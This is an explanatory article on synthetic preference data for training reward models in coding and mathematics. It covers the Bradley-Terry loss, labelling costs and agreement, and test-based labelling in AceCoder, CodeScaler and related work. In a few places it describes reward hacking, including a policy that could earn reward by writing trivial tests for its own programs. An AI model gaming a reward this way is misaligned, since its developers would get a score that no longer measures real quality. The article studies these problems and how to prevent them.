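# Synthetic preference data for reward models in coding, mathematics and reasoning

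## Reward models and the comparisons they learn from

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a task and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use the scores to pick the best of several answers and to train a model to write better ones. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same task, one marked chosen (better) and one marked rejected (worse). At first people marked the answers, but in programming, mathematics and other reasoning tasks, programs and language models now do much of the marking and usually write the answers as well. Synthetic preference data consists of pairs for which a model or a program wrote the answers, decided which is better, or did both.

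Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Answer A sorts the list and, when the list has an even length, averages the two middle values. Answer B sorts the list but always returns a single element, so it fails on lists of even length. A good reward model scores A higher based on the text of the two programs, without running either.

### From a comparison to a score

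A preference pair contains no score. It records only that A beat B, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the labelled outcome:

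loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected)

If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that A wins is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the label marks A as chosen. If the label marks B, the labelled outcome has a probability of 0.18 and the loss is 1.70. Training adjusts the model's parameters over many pairs so that chosen answers score further above rejected ones. For each pair, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability of the labelled outcome. Here it is 0.18 if the label marks A and 0.82, in the opposite direction, if it marks B. A surprising label therefore changes the model much more than an expected one, whether the model or the labeller was wrong.

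The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both does not change the result, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts, set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

### Selecting answers and training models

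The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N: sample N answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *UltraFeedback* with up to 16 answers per prompt from a small open chat model. A single answer beat an older OpenAI model's answer 76.53% of the time, the best of two won 84.64%, and the best of 16 won 91.54%. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, judged these contests and had also labelled much of the data behind the reward model. Some of the gain may therefore come from a closer fit to GPT-4's verdicts rather than from better answers.

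Best-of-N leaves the language model as it was and pays for the improvement with extra sampling on every task. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not train on the raw score r(x, y) of answer y to task x. They used

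R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the policy gave to it before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty. An answer that has become much more likely than it used to be has to earn a correspondingly higher score. The penalty keeps the policy trying varied answers, and keeps those answers close to the kind on which the reward model trained. Without some such restraint a policy can drift into reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

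*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys several forms of reward model used for reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. It can be trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, or as an ordinary classifier if every solution is labelled right or wrong. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the task and the previous steps, so a low score can show where the solution goes wrong. A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict or score, and it can assess whole solutions or single steps.

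### What human comparisons cost, and how often people agree

Although the summaries in the 2020 project were shorter than 48 tokens, a few dozen words at most, labelling the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, held video calls with them and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

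Some of the error in human labels is systematic, and models trained on those labels learn the same bias. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a forerunner of this work, the labellers favoured whole sentences copied from the source text, and the model learned to copy. The 2020 labellers tended to favour longer summaries, and the policies' summaries grew to the maximum length allowed.

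Agreement is lower on open-ended chat. Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. Any two of the students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, where random choice would give 33%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two large datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Agreement often looks much higher in published datasets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar votes on each pair and discarding pairs where even those three were far apart.

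More than three quarters of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved matters such as length, complexity or a vaguely worded request, on which two people can differ without either being wrong. With programs and proofs, the labeller is usually trying to establish a fact, which is slow work. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare pairs of programs, with three developers to a pair. Each pair took 23.4 person-minutes and cost about $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, a set of 340,025 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, would take about 130,000 hours and cost $2.1 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because people who can judge difficult code usually earn more than the minimum wage.

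The developers were also wrong fairly often, though all of them had described themselves as confident. Their majority vote scored 84.9% on telling a correct program from a faulty one, 74.9% on finding the faster program and 59.7% on finding the more secure one. The security score is low because the developers called 73.9% of those pairs a tie, which earned half credit.

The largest record for proofs comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, spent four weeks marking 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions could not remove them. *When LLMs Help – and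 Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of students' solutions 86.67% of the time, and often disagreed because one of them had missed a mistake.

Ninety per cent agreement is higher than in any of the chat studies, but it took olympiad-level judges and a yes-or-no question, on which random answers would agree half the time. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate that each judge erred on about 5% of proofs if the judges erred independently. That assumption is generous, because two careful readers can easily miss the same subtle gap and so agree on a wrong label. Agreement is also lower when the grading is finer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), two experts used the olympiad scale from 0 to 7 to grade 48 solutions with planted errors. They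 gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time.

Long answers are expensive to label because the labeller has to follow every line, and missing a single line can reverse the label. Researchers still rely on experts where the result matters. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses human grading for all its main results, even though the project had built an automatic grader for proofs.

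### The task, the answers and the label

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) represents a training example as a prompt, two responses and a label. Each of these can come from a person or a machine, and calling a dataset "synthetic" does not specify which parts came from a machine. In a typical example, a teacher might set the task, a language model might write answers A and B, and a programmer might mark A as better. That pair has synthetic answers and a human label. If two students write the answers and a language model or a test program marks them, the answers are human and the label is synthetic. A model can also write the task. The distinction matters because an odd task or an unnatural answer gives the reward model practice on the wrong material, whereas a wrong label teaches it something false.

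Broadly, machines have taken over these parts over time, though not in a fixed order. In the 2020 summarisation work, people wrote the posts and supplied every label, while models wrote most of the candidate summaries. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) automated part of the labelling in *Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic. They took prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies and had a model produce two answers to each. They then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which answer better fitted a principle drawn from a short written list. They used its choices as labels for harmlessness, kept human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on the mixture. Besides reducing costs, labelling this way lets a team change its objective by rewriting a principle, without collecting new human labels.

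In 2023, UltraFeedback applied model labelling to general requests on a large scale. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from public datasets and drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 then scored the four side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Ordering the answers by score produced 340,025 pairs. The largest human-labelled set in the project's comparison had 118,263 pairs.

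Researchers soon applied the method to programming. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) places CodeUltraFeedback, a coding counterpart, in the same line of work as Constitutional AI and UltraFeedback. Early reward models for mathematics learned instead from whole solutions labelled right or wrong according to their final answers, with no judge rating their quality.

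Human labelling also continued. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected 8,857 pairs of model-written answers in coding and 4,918 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Three to five people with relevant degrees or work experience labelled each pair, and they were not allowed to use language models for help.

| Dataset | Task | Answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | People (Reddit posts) | Mostly models, some people | People |
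| Harmlessness pairs, Bai and colleagues | People | A model | A model |
| UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues | Public instruction sets | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | Chatbot users | 17 models | Specialists |
| Code changes, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues | A model | Programmers, reworded by a model | The newer version counts as better |

### Where a program can decide

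UltraFeedback also found that GPT-4's verdicts mostly matched those of human judges on writing and general questions but diverged from them on coding, mathematics and logic. When an expert worked out the correct answers to those problems, the resulting tally was close to that of the human judges. Verdicts on how engaging a story is can't be checked this way, because they depend on qualities like pace and originality, on which readers differ.

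For many reasoning tasks, a program can check whether an answer is correct. When the two median functions are run on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, answer A returns the correct median, 2.5, and answer B does not. If a mathematics problem has a known numerical answer, a few lines of code can compare it with the last line of a solution. When one answer passes such a check and the other fails, the two form a preference pair without a judge. The same check can also be used directly in reinforcement learning as a verifiable reward, meaning one given by a program instead of a learned model. Proof assistants such as Lean can check whole proofs, if the proofs are written in the assistant's formal language.

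A learned reward model is useful even when a checker exists, because the checker often works only on the training problems. New questions come without answers, new programs come without tests, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare, but a learned model needs only the text. It can also be faster. Running arbitrary code can require particular hardware and exact software versions, and a fragment of a program may not run at all, whereas one version of the code reward model that Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained outputs its judgment as a single token. Many checks also test only the final result and don't show which step went wrong. A test suite for correct output passes code that is slow, insecure or unreadable, and an answer check passes a correct number reached by bad reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues measured this last problem on competition questions with known answers.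 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached about as many correct final answers as its two closest competitors, but only 59.5% of its answers came with a valid proof.

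## Labelling programs by running tests

A test suite can label a program as right or wrong, but most programming questions come without one. Collections of contest problems have tests, but TACO, one of the largest, holds only about 25,000 problems. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to get past that limit by having language models write the tests. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returned to contest problems and trained a reward model on fewer labels from more reliable tests.

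### AceCoder: one model writes the tests, another filters them

AceCoder began with 124,006 entries from three public collections of Python code. Zeng and colleagues gave each entry to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to write a self-contained question in the style of LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In the same reply, the model wrote about 20 tests. Each test is a line of code stating what the function should return for a given input, for example that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. They call these tests "imagined" because the model supplied the expected values without running any code. Many of those values were wrong.

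To remove the wrong tests, they had a stronger model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program for each question. They ran that program on the tests and deleted every test it failed, then dropped any question with fewer than five remaining tests. This left 87,149 questions with an average of 15.87 tests each, or 1.38 million tests in all.

The filter keeps a test when two models agree on the answer, but both can be wrong. If both treat the lower of the two middle values as the median of an even-length list, the filter keeps a test that gives 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, and a correct program fails it. If only the stronger model makes this mistake, its program fails the correct test, and the filter removes a test that would have exposed the error in other programs. Filtering also cannot add missing tests. If all 20 tests use odd-length lists, a program that mishandles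 even-length lists passes them all.

He, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured in *HARDTESTGEN* how often such tests give the wrong verdict. They rebuilt the AceCoder procedure, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the tests, and applied it to 165 problems from the contest site AtCoder, with 50 sample programs for each. The filtered tests failed 2.59% of the correct programs but passed 32.49% of the incorrect ones.

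So the surviving tests were mostly correct but too easy. A model that has to write both the input and the expected output tends to produce small inputs, for which it is unlikely to make a mistake. Longer tests contain more mistakes, so the filter removes more of the longer tests. In one AtCoder problem, the task is to find the most expensive permitted combination of a main dish and a side dish, with up to 100,000 of each. The surviving tests had no more than five of each, so a program that tried every combination passed, although it would have exceeded the time limit on a large menu.

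Speed matters more in contest problems than in AceCoder's own questions, so AceCoder's data may have a lower error rate. A given error rate does more harm when fewer of the programs are correct. If 20 of 100 programs are correct, tests with the error rates above pass about 19 of the correct programs and 26 of the 80 incorrect ones, so more than half of the passing programs are incorrect. If 60 are correct, the incorrect share of passing programs falls to 18%.

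Wrong tests and weak tests also damage preference pairs differently. A wrong test can reverse a label by failing a correct program. When a weak test lets a flawed program through as the chosen answer, the order is often still defensible, because the rejected program has usually failed for a good reason. The reward model then learns to prefer a half-right program to a worse one, but gets too few examples of the subtle mistakes that separate a half-right program from a correct one.

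### From pass rates to pairs

For each question, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters that they also used as the starting point for the reward model. They ran the programs on the tests and paired two programs only if they met three conditions:

- the better program passes more than 80% of the tests;
- its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above the other program's;
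- the other program passes at least one test.

Zeng and colleagues required a wide margin because a small difference in pass rate may mean nothing. They set the third condition because many programs with a pass rate of zero had failed over a small syntax error or a missing software package. Only 46,618 questions had any two programs that met all the conditions, and these questions yielded 307,509 pairs. Zeng and colleagues trained the reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

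They tested it by best-of-N selection on the coding benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The table gives average scores in per cent, with 64 candidate programs for each problem. The first column of scores gives the model's score with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step and usually does better than a random sample. The last column shows how often at least one of the 64 programs was correct, which is the highest score any selection method could reach.

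| Model writing the programs | Greedy decoding | Chosen by 7B reward model | Chosen by 32B reward model | Any of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.2 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 78.9 |

The gains are large for the weaker models and small for the strongest, and even the 32B reward model captured less than half of the available improvement. More candidates did not always help. On MBPP, the Llama model's score fell from 76.5 with 16 candidates to 74.6 with 64, probably because a larger pool has more wrong programs that the reward model overrates. General-purpose reward models did much worse than AceCoder's. With 16 candidates from the Llama model, the best of three general-purpose models scored 42.5 on average, against 47.7 for AceCoder's 7B model, and one did worse than greedy decoding.

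Filtering the tests also raised the reward model's best-of-16 average, from 45.2 to 47.7 on the Llama model's programs and from 56.6 to 57.6 on Qwen2.5-Coder's.

Zeng and colleagues compared the reward model with the tests behind its labels by using each as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained three models on the harder quarter of the questions, once with the 7B reward model's scores and once with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward model did slightly better, raising the average score from 49.6 to 51.5, against 50.9 with the tests. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the tests did slightly better, raising the average from 55.2 to 55.9, against 55.3 with the reward model. The gap was larger for the base version of that coding model, which is not instruction-tuned. The tests raised its average from 44.4 to 52.3,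 and the reward model raised it to 49.1. The run with the reward model ended below its starting point on three of the four BigCodeBench scores and on LiveCodeBench, and Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking.

AceCoder's reward model was useful for picking programs, but as a training signal it was generally no better than the tests it came from. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu and colleagues aimed to build a reward model that was a better training signal than tests.

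### CodeScaler: fewer problems, verified tests

CodeScaler's labels come from DeepCoder, a set of 24,000 problems drawn from TACO, SYNTHETIC-1 (another public collection) and older LiveCodeBench contests. DeepCoder includes a problem only if it has at least five tests and an official solution passes all of them. This rules out most tests with a wrong expected answer, but it can leave in easy test suites, since an official solution passes those too.

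Zhu and colleagues saved the programs that a model wrote during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open Alibaba model, on DeepCoder for 250 steps, sampling eight programs per problem and using the tests as the reward. The model improves over such a run, so its programs range from poor to good, and its mistakes are the kind that a reward model will later have to spot in training. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and made 52,574 pairs from the rest, about a sixth of AceCoder's total. In each pair, the chosen program passes every test and the rejected one fails at least one.

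In about 30% of the data, they also used programs that the model had written for other problems as the rejected examples. Such a program may be well written and even correct for its own task, so the reward model has to learn to judge whether the code fits the question. On held-out data that included programs for the wrong problem, this raised the chance of ranking a good program above a bad one from 91.1% to 99.0%. Raising the share to 50% brought no further gain.

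The two pair rules can give different results for the same program. Suppose five programs for one question pass 100%, 90%, 50%, 30% and 0% of the tests.

| Programs compared | AceCoder's rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | No pair: lead too small | 1.0 chosen |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 chosen | 1.0 chosen |
| 1.0 and 0.3 | 1.0 chosen | 1.0 chosen |
| 1.0 and 0 | No pair: 0 passes nothing | 1.0 chosen |
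| 0.9 and 0.5 | No pair: lead is exactly 0.4 | No pair |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.9 chosen | No pair |
| 0.9 and 0 | No pair: 0 passes nothing | No pair |

Neither rule makes a pair from the other three combinations, so AceCoder's rule makes three pairs and the strict rule makes four. The program that passes 90% of the tests is the chosen answer in one of AceCoder's pairs and the rejected answer in one of the strict rule's pairs.

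Which label is right depends on why that program failed a test. If the test's expected value is wrong, the program may be correct, and the strict rule penalizes it unfairly. If the test is sound, the program has a bug, and AceCoder's rule uses a buggy program as an example of a good one. A looser rule therefore makes more sense when the tests are imagined, and a strict one when they have been verified.

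Zhu and colleagues compared the rules on DeepCoder by training a second reward model that treated programs passing more than 70% of the tests as chosen. In reinforcement learning, the strict version scored higher on average, 38.56 to 37.94, across LiveCodeBench, MBPP and two sets of contest problems, CodeContests and CodeForces. But the whole advantage comes from MBPP, a set of short exercises, where the strict version led by 4.8 points. The looser version led by 1.1 points on CodeContests and 1.8 on CodeForces. In best-of-8 selection, the strict version scored higher on all four benchmarks, with an average of 42.88 to 42.41. The differences are small and come only from verified tests, so they don't show which rule is better for tests that a model has generated without verification.

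### Keeping the reward model stable in training

When tests provide the reward, a program that doesn't run gets none. A learned reward model scores the text without running the program, so it can give a high score to a plausible program with a missing bracket. CodeScaler therefore checks syntax before scoring. The answer must contain exactly one block of code, and that block must parse as a grammatical program, which is checked without running it. If either check fails, the reward is 0.

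This creates a new problem, because raw scores can be negative. At the start of one run 32.2% of the scores were below zero, so an unparseable program with a reward of 0 would have outranked many valid ones. Zhu and colleagues pass the raw score z of each valid program through the function

f(z) = ln(1 + e^z)

which is always positive and always rises with z. A raw score of −2 becomes 0.13, and a raw score of 3 becomes 3.05. Any program that parses now earns more than one that doesn't, and high scores hardly change.

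CodeScaler started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, so comparing the two can separate the effect of the new training data from that of these safeguards. With the original Skywork model as the reward, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 29.33 after training on DeepCoder. Adding the syntax check and reward shaping raised the average to about 32.0, and replacing the Skywork model with CodeScaler raised it to 38.56, so most of the improvement came from the preference data.

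### Does a learned reward beat the tests?

The main comparison was between CodeScaler and the tests themselves, on three sets of training problems. KodCode and rStarCoder are large synthetic sets, with 447,000 and 418,000 problems. For KodCode, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests, and the project ran them against each other. For rStarCoder, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the expected output was the one most of them agreed on. The figures are averages over the four benchmarks after training. Before training, the 8B model scored 24.96 and the 14B model scored 31.79.

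| Training problems | Model | Tests as reward | CodeScaler as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 37.01 | 38.56 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode | 8B | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode | 14B | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 38.42 | 40.60 |

CodeScaler won all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer-grained scores. When all eight programs for a problem fail, the tests give each a reward of 0, so the model being trained learns nothing about which came closest. The reward model still ranks them.

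The DeepCoder rows need some care, because the reward model had trained on programs for the same problems, with labels based on the same tests. The synthetic sets are a fairer measure of whether it can judge problems outside its training data. On those sets, its margin over the tests was narrower at 14B, and training with the tests gave higher scores on some individual benchmarks. After training on rStarCoder, for instance, the 8B model scored 2.7 points lower on MBPP with CodeScaler than with the tests.

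Two earlier reward models did worse than the tests on DeepCoder. The 8B and 14B models reached 33.19 and 38.17 with AceCoder's 7B reward model, and 29.33 and 35.08 with the Skywork model. AceCoder's reward model is built on an older and slightly smaller base than CodeScaler's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling method.

Next, Zhu and colleagues added 20,000 problems written by GPT-4o, without tests, and trained the 8B model on the combined 44,000. With the Skywork model as the reward, training collapsed, as answers became extremely long and scores dropped rapidly. The best version saved before the collapse averaged 30.98. With AceCoder's reward model, performance declined steadily throughout training, and the reported average was 32.43. CodeScaler's run remained stable and reached 39.60, which is 14.64 points above the untrained model but only about one point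 above the run on DeepCoder alone, so the extra problems contributed little. The run needed no tests for the new problems, though the reward model had already been trained using DeepCoder's tests.

Another of their experiments shows the benefit of verified tests. They trained a second reward model on KodCode's programs and labels, then used each of the two to train the 8B model on rStarCoder's problems.

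| Source of the reward | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on DeepCoder | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
| Reward model trained on KodCode | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

The reward model trained on KodCode labels did worse on average than running rStarCoder's tests, so a learned reward model isn't automatically better than tests. CodeScaler seems to do better on synthetic problems because it carries over what it learned from better tests elsewhere. KodCode also differs from DeepCoder in the kind and difficulty of its problems, so test quality may not explain the whole gap.

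CodeScaler has a clearer advantage in speed. Zhu and colleagues compared it with CURE for selecting among eight programs. CURE, from *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has a model write eight tests and keeps the program that passes the most. The two methods had similar accuracy, but CURE took 3.20 seconds per question on one graphics processor and CodeScaler took 0.31, excluding the time to write the programs. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests. Where tests already exist, running them would take about three and a half times as long as scoring with CodeScaler.

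CodeScaler also makes systematic mistakes. On programs from a training run on DeepCoder, it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and the highest-scoring program in a group was correct 79.8% of the time. Incorrect top-scoring programs tended to be longer than correct ones, by 28%, and to use more algorithmic terms. In one case, a correct 278-character solution scored 3.97, while a 661-character solution that sorted the items in the wrong direction scored 7.53. This weakness was not visibly exploited in longer training. When Zhu and colleagues extended a run from 250 to 650 steps, both the scores and the share of correct programs continued to rise.

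### Replications

All these comparisons come from CodeScaler's own developers, who trained only open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. No other group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026, so the claim that a learned reward can beat verified tests rests on one project.

AceCoder has had more outside use. Zhu and colleagues' runs with its reward model are a partial replication, and they agree with AceCoder's own finding that training with the reward model improves a base model, but by less than training with tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used AceCoder's questions and tests without its reward model. It trained four coding models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the hard questions, and compared the tests with automatic rewards that need less computation. Passing the tests was the best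 reward for Qwen2.5-Coder, whose HumanEval score rose from 88.4% to 91.5%. For the other three models, the study found that static checking, which looks for faults in a program without running it, worked better overall. Training on the tests lowered the HumanEval score of one of them, DiffuCoder, from 65.2% to 59.1%. Running tests also nearly doubled the training time of two of the models.

These results weaken the assumption that passing generated tests is the standard every other reward has to match. They don't show that AceCoder's tests are bad, because a test-based reward is also sparse on hard questions, where most programs fail and receive no reward.

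### Finding and repairing bad tests

Better tests are possible when a trusted solution exists. He et al. have a model write test inputs, along with small programs that generate more inputs, including large ones and ones designed to break slow or careless solutions. They get the outputs by running human-written solutions, and keep the tests if two such solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This produced tests for 26,600 problems at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

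The difference is greatest on hard problems. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the programs, only 8% of those that passed the tests with directly written inputs were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the full set of tests. With the same directly written inputs, the figure for GPT-4o was 47%, because more of its programs were correct to begin with. A test suite that seems adequate for a strong model can therefore pass mostly incorrect programs from a weaker one.

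He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, comparing different tests for the same problems. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, training with TACO's tests lowered the model's success rate from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new ones.

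If no human solution exists, a model can write a simple one that tries every possibility. This program is slow but easier to get right, and it can supply the expected answers for small inputs. One more test, with the largest permitted input, checks only whether a program finishes in time. On the AtCoder problems, this method cut the share of incorrect programs that passed from 32.49% to 17.67%, without failing more of the correct ones.

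Agreement among several solutions is a weaker safeguard. Zhu and colleagues describe an rStarCoder problem about arranging flowers, whose input can be any number from 3 to 30. The tests cover only 3 to 9, probably because the model-written solutions did not agree on larger inputs. A program whose running time grows exponentially passes all seven tests but would time out on inputs near 30. Requiring agreement removed the hardest tests, as AceCoder's filter did.

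Adding tests can also introduce labelling errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that an extra test can never make a failing program pass, so it can only reduce the number of incorrect programs that slip through, but it can fail correct programs if it is too slow or breaks the problem's own rules. Extra generated tests lowered the share of incorrect programs that passed on 120 of 257 problems. On one problem they caught 26 incorrect programs and failed three that had counted as correct, and manual inspection confirmed that the change had corrected the labels. If several different tests reject the same family of programs, the programs probably share a bug, but if one isolated test rejects many programs known to be good, the test is more likely to be at fault.

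Programs known to be faulty can also guide the choice of tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) groups tests by which faulty programs they catch and selects a set that covers many kinds of error, because additional tests that catch the same bug add little.

### Training test writers and program writers together

A fixed set of tests becomes less useful as the model improves, because the remaining bugs are the ones that the tests miss. Several projects therefore train the test writer too. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that, before such training, only 28.6% of the tests that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote for LiveCodeBench problems were correct, and 18.9% of those for CodeForces.

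They also worked out when such unreliable tests can still rank programs properly. Let p be the probability that a generated test is correct, a the probability that an incorrect program passes a correct test, and b the probability that an incorrect program passes a wrong test. A correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one, so it passes a share p of the tests. An incorrect program passes a share pa + (1 − p)b. The correct program's average lead per test is the difference:

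μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, more tests make the ranking more reliable, and with enough of them the correct program almost always wins. Suppose that 60% of the tests are correct (p = 0.6), and that incorrect programs pass 40% of the correct tests (a = 0.4) and 10% of the wrong ones (b = 0.1). Then μ = 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the ranking works even though 40% of the tests are wrong. b is usually small because a bug rarely matches a wrong test by accident, but it becomes large when the test writer and the program writer misread the question in the same way. With p = 0.4, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, μ is −0.14, and each additional test favours the incorrect program on average.

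CURE trains one model to write both programs and tests, and uses an estimate of μ as the reward for tests. A test that passes every correct program earns a point for each incorrect program it fails, and a test that fails any correct program loses a point for each incorrect program it passes. The method needs some trusted tests to identify the correct programs, but no reference solutions. After training, 57.7% of the 7B model's tests for LiveCodeBench were correct. Across the 7B and 14B models, accuracy on a single attempt rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and accuracy when choosing among 16 programs with 16 generated tests rose by an average of 9.0.

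*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write tests in two stages, using a reference solution. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a test that agrees with the reference. Once about 75% of the tests agree, a test must also make a particular incorrect program fail. Starting with the second stage didn't work for a small model because it almost never earned a reward. The paper also compares generated tests with a general-purpose reward model for selecting programs. With an untrained 7B model, the reward model was the better selector, averaging 35.19 against 33.46 for the tests. After the two-stage training, the tests were better, averaging 44.57 against 41.30 for the reward model.

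If one model writes both the programs and the tests, and can see its own program while writing the tests, it can earn reward by writing trivial tests that the program passes. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by training two models with opposed rewards. One is rewarded for writing programs that pass, and the other for writing valid tests that programs fail. The test writer can then safely read the program and target its weak points. When a test has the wrong expected output, the method replaces that output with the reference solution's. The training questions and solutions come from KodCode, so the method would treat a mistake in a model-written reference solution as correct. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, which also trains two models against each other.

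*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by using no trusted tests or solutions. A model writes eight programs and eight tests for each problem, and the method runs every program on every test. A selection rule then uses the pattern of passes to pick the programs most likely to be correct. Those programs earn a reward, and so do the tests that agree with them. To discourage trivial tests, the method makes small random changes to a selected program and gives extra reward to tests that detect the changes.

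Their results also show that training can lower coding scores when the test writer doesn't improve. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct started with an average coding score of 34.7. Training it on a fixed set of its own tests lowered the score to 31.1, and training it on fresh tests from a test writer that wasn't itself trained lowered it to 32.9. Training both roles raised it to between 35.1 and 39.8, depending on the selection rule. AceCoder had gained from fixed generated tests, but it had filtered them through a much stronger model.

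Fan and colleagues checked the selected programs against official tests and found that, even with both roles in training, the share of incorrect programs fluctuated and sometimes grew over time. This happened because each selection rule makes fixed assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are. They needed only ten problems with trusted solutions and tests to readjust the rule at every step, and the average score rose to 42.2.

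## Labelling code quality that tests cannot decide

A median function that passes every test may still sort the list again each time it looks up a value, hold several copies of the data in memory, or use confusing variable names. It may also run its input as code, which could let an attacker take control of the machine.

Other automatic checks catch only some of these faults, as Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš point out in *Themis* (2026). Running times are noisy unless the programs run in a tightly controlled environment. Static analysers mostly match known surface patterns, so they miss vulnerabilities that depend on other parts of the system. Most code in real projects also needs outside packages and can't run alone. A single file in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift often won't even compile by itself.

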